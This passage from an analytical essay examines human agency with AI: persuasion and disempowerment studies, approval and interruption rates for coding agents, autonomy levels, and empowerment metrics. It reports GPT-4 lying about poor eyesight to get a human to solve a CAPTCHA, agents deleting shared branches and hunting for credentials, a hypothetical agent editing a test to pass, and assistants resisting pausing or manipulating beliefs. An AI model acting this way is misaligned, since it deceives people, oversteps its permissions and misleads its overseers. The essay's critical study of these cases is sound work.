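The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* reports a similar result for social media posts. Models from different companies changed the positions expressed in posts even when told to preserve the meaning. The changes tended to favour gun control and marijuana legalisation, and to oppose atheism and the death penalty. The researchers also recreated a feature of the social network X that uses the model Grok to explain posts. Grok's explanations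 were more supportive of posts against abortion than of posts for abortion rights, and the researchers traced the difference to a single instruction to "challenge mainstream narratives if necessary".

In that case, asking whether the user or the machine is the source of agency leaves out the most important party, whoever wrote the instruction. They influenced what thousands of people read without taking part in any of their sessions.

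### Disempowerment in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how often people hand over their judgement in ordinary use, which experiments with slanted assistants cannot show. They examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they used language models to classify and summarise the conversations. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic.

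They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Suppose she is deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her position.

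A transcript rarely reveals someone's real values, so the study mainly measured the potential for each kind of harm. It also counted conversations with signs that the harm had happened, such as regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Category | Severe cases, as the study defines them | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms delusions or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
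| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically hands moral judgement to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands many decisions and actions to the AI | 0.01% to 0.1% | 0.018% |

The last column also includes cases of moderate potential, so it isn't a share of the column before it. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but in under 1% of those about software, the most common subject. The rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

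The figures are rough for several reasons. They cover one company's assistant, and Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation in isolation, so they usually couldn't see what the person did afterwards. The classifier's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. The researchers consider their counts of actual harm a lower bound. They also found that disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations that users had chosen to rate, but could not determine why.

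Some users sent partners or relatives messages that the AI had drafted, then regretted it and came back to say things like "it wasn't me". But most users who had adopted false beliefs went on believing them. Conversations with signs of distorted action received fewer positive ratings than average, while those in which users had adopted false beliefs received more. People complained when they could still compare what they had done with what they wanted. If an assistant has changed the belief or value that a person would use to judge it, she may see nothing to complain about.

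### A borrowed goal at the approval desk

Suppose the informed chooser spends a month drafting the laboratory's spending policy with a writing assistant that keeps suggesting text in praise of thrift. By the end, she wants to run the cheaper experiment whether or not it will succeed, and we can call her the convert. On each run, the cheaper experiment is equally likely to be A or B, regardless of which is the good one. The desk's AI still recommends the experiment it predicts will succeed and has no information about prices. The convert now gets 500 successes in 1,000 runs, whereas before every run succeeded.

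She does very well on the tests from the earlier sections:

- By the structural classifications she is still a gate who performs an endpoint action.
- If a technician swaps the wires behind the buttons and tells her, she swaps her presses. The causal test therefore identifies the button as her decision and low cost as her utility.
- The goal of running the cheaper experiment predicts every press, so she gets the maximum MEG score for one choice between two buttons, 0.69.
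- Her presses are unrelated to the recommendation, so her share under the ResQu model is 1. It was 0.469 before the assistant changed her mind. Noise doesn't explain the increase, because anyone who knows the prices can predict what she will press.

She even meets the standard in *Cyborgism*, since nobody else's preferences affect the choice while she is at the desk. These tests measure how well a person's choices serve her goals and how much they determine the result, but not where the goals came from.

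Adding the writing assistant to the calculation doesn't necessarily help. Its slant was the same all month, and knowing a constant removes no uncertainty, so the human share stays at 1. The causal method does better if an auditor can vary the slant. A different slant would have given the convert a different rule at the desk, so the method would draw an arrow from the slant to her rule. The experiments with slanted assistants make a similar comparison between groups of people. But the method would also draw an arrow to her rule from a colleague who honestly convinced her that the laboratory was running out of money.

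### Can a system that serves our intentions deplete our agency?

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that this problem undermines a common standard of AI safety, that a system should do what people intend. They describe such a system as choosing the action it expects a person to rate most highly, given her goal. The system can get better ratings by serving the goal well or by changing it into one that is easier to serve. They expect advanced systems to end up changing people's goals, because people with simple, predictable goals are easier to satisfy.

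They think people might not notice. According to one neuroscience theory, people feel in control when the result of an action matches what they expected. That comparison helps a person tell whether she moved her own arm, but not whether someone else gave her the idea to move it.

Their remedy is to make the system evaluate its effect on human agency separately from its effect on approval. They define a person's agency at time t as

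F_t = Σ f(g_i,t),

where the g_i,t are the goals open to her and f measures how much each contributes to her long-term well-being, including how able she is to achieve it. With a plain sum, a large gain on one goal could make up for the complete loss of another. To prevent this, they multiply the new value of each goal by a weight. The weight is 1 if the goal has kept its value or gained, and a penalty factor ζ if it has lost value.

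As written, the penalty has no effect when a goal loses all its value. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action would raise one to 11 and reduce the other to 0. The lost goal contributes ζ × 0, which is 0 for any finite penalty factor ζ, so the total rises from 10 to 11. A penalty based on the amount of value lost would avoid the problem.

Mitelut and colleagues also ran simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions. In the simplest one, the actions give a reward of 1 every time, 4 a quarter of the time, 10 a tenth of the time, or 100 one time in a hundred. Each averages 1, and the person chooses at random. An AI that learned by watching her should have rated the actions equally, but in ten runs of 10,000 steps it ranked them best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, respectively. The AI had no influence over her in this simulation, so the result shows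 only that chance can give an AI preferences that the person doesn't share.

They then let how much the person valued each action drift at random, and she kept using all four. Finally, they added an AI that recommended the action it estimated she valued most and slightly increased that action's value to her. This influence was only 1/200 as strong as the random ones, but she ended up choosing a single action nearly all the time.

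Such a weak influence can matter if it always pushes in the same direction. If random events push a value up or down by 1 at each step, most of the pushes cancel, and after 10,000 steps the value is typically about 100 from where it started. A constant nudge of 0.005 in one direction adds up to 50 over the same number of steps. The effect can also reinforce itself as people follow the recommendation and the AI learns from their choices. Giving the AI only the person's original values slowed the narrowing but did not stop it, while a fixed limit on how far the AI could change values did preserve her choices.

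The simulation assumes that a recommendation makes people value the recommended option more, which is the most disputed step. There is some evidence of a similar effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer and could then change their own. They changed it 32.72% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% when it agreed. These judgements were about faces rather than goals, so the writing experiments, which measured attitudes, are more relevant. But those experiments don't show that small shifts persist and accumulate over thousands of sessions.

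The programmers built the nudge into the simulated AI, so it did not discover that changing people is a good strategy. Sharma and colleagues tested a related possibility with a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will like and that developers use in training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude generate 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. This single test on artificial prompts gives little support to the idea that optimising for approval always pushes towards taking over people's judgement. The higher ratings that real users gave to disempowering conversations are more worrying.

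It is also debatable whether the simulated person lost anything. The four actions were equally good at the start, and her total reward was higher with the AI than without it. Mitelut and colleagues count the narrowing as a loss because they value keeping options open. Valuing open options is different from wanting people to set their own goals, and they say in a footnote that AI systems that choose people's goals might even be safer. A system could therefore protect agency in their sense and still be the source of a person's goal.

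### Influence and replacement

One objection to Mitelut and colleagues is that teachers, friends and books change people's goals all the time. Mitelut and colleagues accept this, writing in an appendix that openness to persuasion is "a feature not a failure mode" of human evolution. If every change of goal from outside counted as a loss of agency, a student whose teacher inspired her to become a doctor would have lost agency, and hardly anyone would be the source of their own goals. This is a good objection to any rule against influencing goals, but a person may still be in charge of a goal after some kinds of influence and not after others.

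One criterion could be whether she stands by the new goal after learning exactly how she came to have it. The student probably would. Regret is a similar test, and it identified some of the clearest cases in Claude's conversations. But people who learned that their writing assistant had been biased kept their shifted attitudes. They may have considered the arguments and agreed with them, or knowing about the bias may not have been enough to undo its effect. This criterion can't separate the two explanations, and it is least reliable when the influence has been most complete.

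Sharma and colleagues use a person's deeper values, the principles that guide her across many situations, as the standard for disempowerment. She can change her mind about a forest without being disempowered if the new view fits those principles better. They count a person who chooses to rely on an adviser as disempowered only if this leads her to false beliefs, to judgements that aren't her own or to actions that conflict with her values.

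An auditor could test this by taking the method that distinguished the people at the desk and applying it to a person's goals instead of her button presses. The auditor would change the reasons for a goal while keeping the assistant the same, then do the reverse. Suppose the convert learns that the laboratory has plenty of money. If she wanted to save money for the laboratory's sake, she should lose interest in the cheaper experiment. The assistant influenced her, but her goal still depends on something she cares about. If the news makes no difference, but she starts to favour expensive experiments after a month with an assistant that praises ambition, then her goal depends on the assistant's settings, which makes her a follower in what she wants even though she makes every choice at the desk herself.

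Most real cases will fall between the two. The 2023 experiment varied only the assistant, and opposite slants moved opinions by similar amounts in opposite directions. That alone doesn't show replacement, since two honest advocates might have the same effect on two audiences who each heard only one side. A better experiment would also give everyone the other side's case afterward and measure how much of the shift remained.

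Even that approach needs something stable to test against, and deeper values can change too. Sharma and colleagues warn that small distortions can compound, as when someone makes decisions based on borrowed values and then lives in the circumstances those decisions create. After several years, the convert might have chosen her job and friends to suit her love of thrift, and her deeper values might support it too. An auditor could detect the change from a record of what she wanted before she first used the assistant, but would still have to work out whether she had good reasons for it.

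## Coding agents that ask for approval

A person can set her goals entirely herself and still leave most of the decisions about how to reach them to a machine. Many software developers now work this way with coding agents, programs built on a language model that write code and run commands on a developer's computer. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) reports that the number of people using OpenAI's agent, Codex, grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic has published detailed figures on how people supervise its agent, Claude Code.

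### From a request to a command

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why her shop's website charges some customers twice, and to fix it. A session might go like this:

1. She types the task, in as much or as little detail as she likes.
2. The agent reads the code and makes a plan, such as reproducing the fault, finding its cause, changing the code and testing the change.
3. It proposes an edit or a command, and waits for her permission.
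4. It reads the result and picks the next step. If a test fails, it may look for another cause or decide that the test itself is wrong.
5. It carries on until it judges the task finished, needs something from her, or she interrupts.

The developer supplies the goal, and the agent chooses most of the subgoals. The agent proposes each action and the developer allows it, so both contribute to it. While she has to approve every action, she is a gate, able to block any of them. If she turns on automatic approval, she becomes a switch, able only to stop the agent or let it run. If she also assigns a long task and walks away, she is in much the same position as the owner of a genie, who makes a wish but doesn't direct how it is carried out.

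Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) estimates who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A language model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. They made only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

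These averages weight all decisions equally, but a single subgoal can matter more than everything else in the session. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent searched the shared server for branches matching a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the local copies. Another agent hit a login error and began searching for other credentials. In both cases the user set the goal, but the agent added the subgoal that caused the trouble.

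### How often people approve and interrupt

By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests. Users can also choose to approve every action automatically. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions.

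More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts work until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it.

Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how users oversee Claude. New users check each step beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. The company concludes that overseers need to be able to intervene when it matters, and it advises policymakers against requiring a person to approve every action.

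The figures come from Anthropic's records, which link each user's sessions. They cover one product, which people use mainly for software work, and users can test the results of that work. The experience curves include only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged at least about five a day, and such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. Anthropic adds that some of the rise may reflect users changing the default setting to suit their preferences.

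Its other data suggest that people intervene less as agents take on more. Among Anthropic's staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. In software that other companies had built on Claude, Claude classified 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks as involving a person, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both percentages are probably too high, because Claude sometimes classified actions as involving a person when they didn't.

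Usage records don't show how closely people read what they approve. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 users of coding agents about this, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. For individual kinds of action, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.

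Among people who closely reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for the others was 67%, a difference that could easily be chance. A developer may therefore read every line of the finished program without noticing that the agent deleted some data while writing it, because the deletion does not appear in the code.

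The survey gives some support to Anthropic's picture of active monitoring, since 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. But those who gave agents more freedom also tended to approve more actions without close review, and they didn't use more safeguards. The answers were self-reported, and the sample was not representative. Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two thirds of submissions, mostly because respondents had finished implausibly fast.

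### Why the rates do not show who steers

Interruption rates can't distinguish an informed person from one who interrupts at random, just as override rates couldn't at the approval desk. Suppose the desk's AI now runs its recommended experiment automatically unless the person interrupts and picks the other one. An informed person who is sometimes too slow interrupts on 5% of runs, always when the AI is wrong, and gets 950 successes in a thousand. With practice, she interrupts on 9% of runs and gets 990. For someone who interrupts at random, the same rise in interruptions reduces successes from 860 to 828.

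Another difference is that approval rates are measured per action and interruption rates per turn. A single prompt to Claude Code sets off about ten actions on average. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of sessions that open-source developers chose to share, has a similar ratio, with about 2 million actions for 229,000 prompts. If five of the ten actions needed permission and the user refused each with a probability of 7%, she would refuse at least one in 1 − 0.93^5, or 30%, of turns. Real refusals probably cluster, which would lower the figure. Still, a user who stops approving each action and instead interrupts 9% of turns could be correcting the agent less often than before, even though she interrupts more. An interruption may also come too late, after the agent has deleted the branches.

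Some interruptions don't redirect the work. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% the user changed the requirements. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupted for the same mix of reasons, at least 3% of their turns would include a correction or a new requirement.

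The reasons developers gave Wu and colleagues for intervening are more informative than the rates. The most common was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65%), and 51% said it had changed more than they asked for. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. Developers who gave either of the first two reasons were comparing the agent's subgoals with what they wanted, which is much closer to steering than checking whether a command is dangerous.

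A person who never interrupts may also be steering well. In Anthropic's study of expertise, a prompt from someone who seemed expert in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. An accountant who specifies exactly which rules a program must enforce has less to correct later. But runs were even longer, at about 16 actions, in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, so a long run without interruptions can follow either precise direction or hardly any.

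Approving every action doesn't guarantee control over the subgoals, because a subgoal may be apparent only from several actions taken together. Suppose the agent working on the shop's website decides that a failing test is mistaken. It asks to open the test file, change a line, and run the tests again. Each request looks routine, so the developer approves all three. The test now passes, but the payment code still charges customers twice. She would have refused if the agent had told her it planned to change the test instead of the payment code.

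Agents sometimes ask the user such questions. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight. In 35% of the stops the company sampled, Claude offered a choice between approaches. A user who picks one makes a planning decision, but only among options Claude chose. She also depends on Claude to recognise which decisions she would want to make, and the agent that deleted the branches didn't ask when it should have.

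### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues classify agents into five levels by the user's role. They illustrate each level with the same agent and the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI. The last column applies each role to programming.

| User's role | Who does what on the economic question | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and does the research; the agent suggests searches and summarises on request | She writes the program and the agent completes lines |
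| Collaborator | Both plan and work, and the user can take over any task | She edits the plan and some of the files herself |
| Consultant | The agent leads and asks for the user's views, but she cannot take over directly | She answers questions about which approach to use |
| Approver | The agent decides almost everything, and stops only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs a signature for something consequential | She permits a change to the live website |
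| Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read the log or shut it down | She reads the log of a finished job |

Claude Code with its default settings is closest to the approver level, but it has features of several others. It waits for permission before every edit or command, much like an agent at the operator level, which does nothing it has proposed until the user agrees. It also leads the work and asks the user which approach to take, as a consultant-level agent does. The user can change the files herself, like a collaborator. If she turns on automatic approval, she is no longer an approver, but she isn't an observer either, because she can still redirect the work. The scheme assumes that an agent that does more of the planning will also need permission less often, but in coding agents the amount of planning doesn't determine how often the agent needs permission.

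This may be why participants found the options hard to interpret when Wu and colleagues tried out a question based on the five roles. The researchers replaced the options with a simple scale from close supervision to independent work. On that scale, differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning.

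Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as its designer's decision. Anthropic describes autonomy in practice as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product". This fits the evidence better, because people use the same product in different ways. A designer can still set limits, for example by leaving out automatic approval. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate.

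*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But a lower level does not always mean less risk. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money after one simple approval is about as risky as one that can earn it without approval.

They also suggest measuring an agent's level by how much help it needs. A tester first runs the agent alone. If its success rate is below a chosen threshold, she adds approvals and rejections, then consultation, and so on until it passes. At the original approval desk, where nothing runs until the person presses a button, the AI would fail alone. The follower's approvals would be enough for it to pass at a threshold of 85%, but at 95% it would need the informed chooser. The certificate would record only the person's role, even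 though the result also depends on what she knows.

The approver can be an automated system. In March 2026, an automatic reviewer at OpenAI approved 99.1% of the Codex actions that needed permission to go beyond the agent's usual limits.

### People who carry out a machine's plan

An agent can also plan and leave a person to act. *The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) discusses a test in which the Alignment Research Center, a safety research organisation, had the language model GPT-4 try to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The testers prompted it to consider using TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do small jobs. The worker it contacted asked whether it was a robot. After another prompt to reason about its answer, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with poor eyesight, and the worker solved the puzzle.

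The worker was essential to the plan and could have refused to help, but the model had concealed the plan's purpose. The testers had set the overall goal and suggested the hire, so the plan did not come only from the model. The model contributed the lie, which determined what the worker believed when deciding whether to help.

Calderonio compares AI systems to a factory where robots build cars, but only after a person presses a button for each one. In one version, a part is missing and the robots redesign the car to do without it. He argues that the robots have only executed their program, and that AI's need for a human to start it counts against calling it an agent. That need may affect who deserves the blame for a faulty car, but the person who pressed the button did not choose the new design and might not have known about it.

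### Goals that pass from one agent to another

People took part in these examples, but according to Levine, the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 got even their goal from another agent.

To describe chains of delegation, Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts, from the delegator, whoever assigns the agent a task. A developer who gives a coding agent a job is normally both. If the agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the developer is still the principal, but the first agent is the delegator of that part.

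The second agent might then follow its instructions and still do something the developer never wanted. For example, the first agent might misread "clean up old branches" and tell the second to delete everything on the shared server. More consultation between the agents would not necessarily help. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. The second agent could therefore ask the first agent about every step, and count as having little autonomy, without any person seeing the questions.

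## Assistants trained to increase the user's control

Developers could try to train an assistant to let its user steer, but rewarding it for answers that people like may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues found that their preference model sometimes chose a disempowering answer when an alternative without that problem was available, and they suggest making empowerment part of the training signal. Empowerment already has a mathematical definition, and several teams have trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment in that sense.

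### Control as the capacity of a channel

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, sought a single quantity that any animal or robot would benefit from increasing. They noticed that sugar gives a bacterium more options, that money does the same for a person, and that strategy in the board game Othello improved once players considered how many moves they had. But the number of available actions can be a misleading measure of options, because two actions may have the same result and one action may have several possible results.

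They therefore treated the world as a communication channel. The agent's actions are the message sent, and what it senses later is the message received. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information the actions can carry:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S).

Here A is a sequence of actions, S is what the agent senses after the last of them, and p(a) is any way of choosing the actions, including at random. The mutual information I(A; S) is H(S) − H(S | A), which is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about what the agent senses.

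Suppose a lift has four buttons, two of which lead to the same floor. The passenger can choose among three floors, so her empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. If each button led to a different floor, it would be 2 bits. If the lift ignored the buttons and picked floors at random, knowing which button she pressed would not help predict the floor, and her empowerment would be zero.

Only effects that the agent can sense count toward empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues note that a person may be able to make a neuron in her brain fire, but if she never perceives any effect, she won't know that she has this control. By this strict definition, someone at the approval desk who never learns the results has no empowerment over success. Later work usually measures control over the state of the world instead, as do the calculations below.

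### Available and exercised control at the desk

Everyone at the desk can run either experiment, so control over which one runs is 1 bit for the follower, the random overrider and the informed chooser alike. Control over success depends on what they know. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024) describes a version of empowerment for such cases, which works out the capacity separately for each situation the agent can recognise and then takes the average. At the desk it gives the following:

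- With no information, both buttons succeed half the time. Nothing the person does changes her chances, so she has 0 bits of control.
- With the recommendation, she can accept it and succeed 90% of the time, or reverse it and succeed 10% of the time. If she did each equally often, there would be 1 bit of uncertainty about the result, and 0.469 bits would remain for someone who knew which she had done. Her control is the difference, 0.531 bits.
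- With the right answer, she can succeed or fail at will, so she has 1 bit.

The AI's advice therefore raises the follower's control over success from 0 to 0.531 bits, even though she always obeys. The random overrider gains just as much. Empowerment measures the control available to a person, whether or not she exercises it. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment – an Introduction*, stress that the behaviour that achieves the channel's capacity differs from the agent's actual behaviour. For example, the informed chooser has one bit of control over success, but she would have to fail on purpose in half her runs to use all of it.

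An analyst can instead calculate the mutual information from a person's actual choices, which researchers call effective empowerment. Given what they know, the follower and the informed chooser each act in only one way, so both score zero. The random overrider succeeds 82% of the time, which leaves 0.680 bits of uncertainty about the result, and subtracting 0.469 gives her 0.211 bits. The ResQu model has the same problem with noise. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, explain that people who pursue a goal well tend to act predictably, while someone maximising this kind of information has to act at random. Effective empowerment is therefore also a poor measure of exercised control.

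A person can also be wrong about her control. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes objective empowerment, calculated from how the world works, from subjective empowerment, calculated from how the agent believes it works. If someone secretly disconnected the desk's buttons and let a coin choose the experiment, the person would still believe she had 1 bit of control over which one ran, but she would have none. Control can also shrink over time. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that the freedom to ignore advice applies to a single exchange, and that growing reliance can reduce what a person can guarantee for herself.

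### Helping without guessing the goal

Many assistants try to infer what a person wants before they help her. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed increasing her empowerment instead. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot can clear a path without knowing where she is going, and she still does the walking. During training, the assistant receives the reward

R = R_original + c × E_human,

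where R_original covers general requirements such as avoiding collisions, E_human is an estimate of the person's empowerment, and c sets how much it counts.

Du and colleagues first tested this on a simulated person in a grid, surrounded by heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The assistant sampled 1,000 possible futures and estimated her control as the logarithm of the number of distinct end states. With this assistant, the person always reached her goal from the centre of the grid, in 4.8 steps on average. An assistant that inferred her goal got her there faster, in 2.6 steps, when it had two candidate goals and one of them was right. When the true goal wasn't on its list, she succeeded only 55% of the time. The assistant sometimes put a block on the square she wanted, and she then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further clue about her goal.

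Twenty people then played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, with a copilot that could change their commands but wasn't given the landing site's location. Estimating empowerment properly would have been too slow, so Du and colleagues instead used the spread of the craft's final positions over ten random simulated flights. Players landed successfully 33% of the time with a copilot trained with this extra term and 17% of the time with one trained without it.

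Players' comments suggest that the better copilot steadied the craft but took away some of their sideways control. When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering, presumably because a craft that has landed can't move anywhere else. An assistant rewarded for the options a person has can therefore stop that person from using them.

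*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) replaced the random simulations with an estimate learned from experience. The assistant's reward is roughly how much knowing the human's action, in addition to the assistant's, improves predictions of the future. This is effective empowerment, so it depends on what the person actually does.

### Writing the predictable part and stopping

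Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, brought the idea to programming assistants that suggest code as a person types. Such an assistant may propose a long block that starts well and then makes a wrong assumption, which the user has to find and repair. Their training method, Empower, needs only a collection of existing programs:

1. Cut a program at a random point.
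2. Have a language model estimate the probability of the text that really follows the cut, first for one token, then for two, and so on.
3. Keep the longest stretch whose total probability stays above a threshold, 2^−η.
4. Train the assistant to write that stretch when it sees the text before the cut, and then to stop.

Suppose the next five tokens complete the first line of a loop, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.99, 0.90, 0.97 and 0.99. Their product is 0.81. The sixth token starts the loop's body, where the programmer could do many things, and has a probability of 0.30. Including it would reduce the product to 0.24. With η at 0.32, the threshold is 0.80, so the assistant learns to finish the line and stop.

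The link with empowerment is that a person's next token can't carry more information about the later text than there is uncertainty about the token itself:

I(next token; later text) ≤ H(next token).

If one token has a probability of 99% and a single alternative has the rest, the uncertainty is 0.08 bits. Typing the likely token gives the user almost no influence, so the assistant can type it for her. If four tokens are equally likely, her choice could carry up to 2 bits, so the assistant leaves it to her. Loom offers several continuations at such a point, but Empower's user has to write the next step herself, so she isn't limited to the assistant's ideas.

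The inequality only works in one direction, so a token that is hard to predict need not matter much. A variable's name, for example, may be hard to predict and appear throughout the later code without changing what the program does. A predictable token can also be wrong for a particular user. If nine programmers in ten would store customers' addresses at this point, the assistant may write that step for the tenth, who has decided not to store them. She can reject the suggestion, but the method has classed her decision as one not worth leaving to her.

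### Testing Empower

Ellis and colleagues trained assistants on a language model's attempted solutions to 4,138 programming problems. The same model, Gemma-3-27B-it, then played the human in a simulation with 554 new problems. In each round, it accepted or rejected the assistant's suggestion and added up to ten tokens of its own.

The baselines included the same assistants without further training, some of them limited to suggestions of 10 or 20 tokens. Other baselines were trained to write the next 10 tokens, the next 20, or a random number up to 30. Empower led to the highest share of correct programs, and with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the assistant, the share was more than double that of the best baseline. The assistants had been trained on code written by the same model that played the human, but Empower also led to more correct programs when a different model played the human.

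Eighteen people then took part in a double-blind study. Each spent 25 minutes alone on a Python problem, then 15 minutes with each of two assistants in random order. One assistant used Empower, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion.

| | Empower | Untrained model, 20-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | 208 | 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
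| Share accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 said they would enjoy using Empower more. Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, which could easily be chance. Judging from the figures, each person accepted about 17 suggestions from Empower and 21 from the other assistant, so Empower's higher acceptance rate comes from making fewer suggestions. The deletion result is also weaker than it looks, because if accepted suggestions were of average length, people deleted about 22% of what they accepted from Empower and 16% from the untrained model.

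People evidently liked an assistant that interrupted less. But the study can't show that they liked it because it stopped at the right places, since Empower had also received extra training on code and the other assistant had not. After a pilot study, Ellis and colleagues also set η to 4, a much looser threshold than in the simulation, so the assistant had trained on stretches with a probability as low as 1/16. In the loop example, it would have written past the first 0.30 choice and a second one like it, and stopped only at a third. None of these figures measures how well the finished program matched what its author wanted.

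### Control that serves none of the user's goals

Empowerment can be calculated without knowing what anyone wants, which is convenient for training but can lead to absurd results. In an example by Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, a person has four possible goals and three moves, and an assistant decides which parts of the world respond to her. It can let her flip any of seven switches that have nothing to do with her goals. She then has eight options per move, counting doing nothing, and 8³ possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. Or it can let her reach one of the four goals, on any of the three moves, or reach none. That makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore gives her the switches and leaves her unable to reach any of the goals.

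Du and colleagues accept that inferring the goal works better when it is easy to infer, and suggest combining the two methods. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, reply by changing the measure. For each goal g that a person might have, they estimate her chance C_g of attaining it if she pursued it, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

log₂ Σ C_g^ζ.

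A person who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits. In the example, the board of switches gives her no chance of attaining any goal, while the helpful assistant gives her 2 bits.

The calculation uses a model of how the person really behaves, which makes it informative at the desk. Suppose each person might want the experiment to succeed or to fail. Only the informed chooser and the follower who obeys because she wants success would act differently if they wanted failure. Without a discount and with ζ set to 1, a value that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow but Heitzig and Potham do not, the figures in bits are:

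| Person | Available control over success | Effective empowerment | Power to attain either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual follower | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Follower who wants success | 0.531 | 0 | 0.848 |
| Random overrider | 0.531 | 0.211 | 0 |
| Informed chooser | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The measure in the last column separates the two followers whom *Cyborgism* could not distinguish, and it gives no credit for noise. I think it comes closer than empowerment to the 2023 proposal's aim. But it depends on what people would do if they wanted something else, which ordinary logs don't record. It also doesn't account for where a goal came from, so the convert whose writing assistant taught her to love thrift would still get the full 1 bit.

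Even then, an assistant might increase the measure in unwelcome ways. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) lists possible side effects of maximising human power, including manipulating people's beliefs and sometimes refusing to be paused. The paper leaves open whether these are undesirable, because they would occur only when they increased people's total power. It calls for independent attempts to find faults in the approach.

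### Estimating control from a log

Exact empowerment is hard to calculate outside small examples, because the analyst has to consider every sequence of actions and its possible results. The methods above use substitutes that are easier to calculate. The Lunar Lander copilot used the spread of positions, and Empower uses a one-sample estimate of an upper bound on effective empowerment. These substitutes can produce useful assistants, but an assistant's success at its task doesn't show that its estimate of control was accurate.

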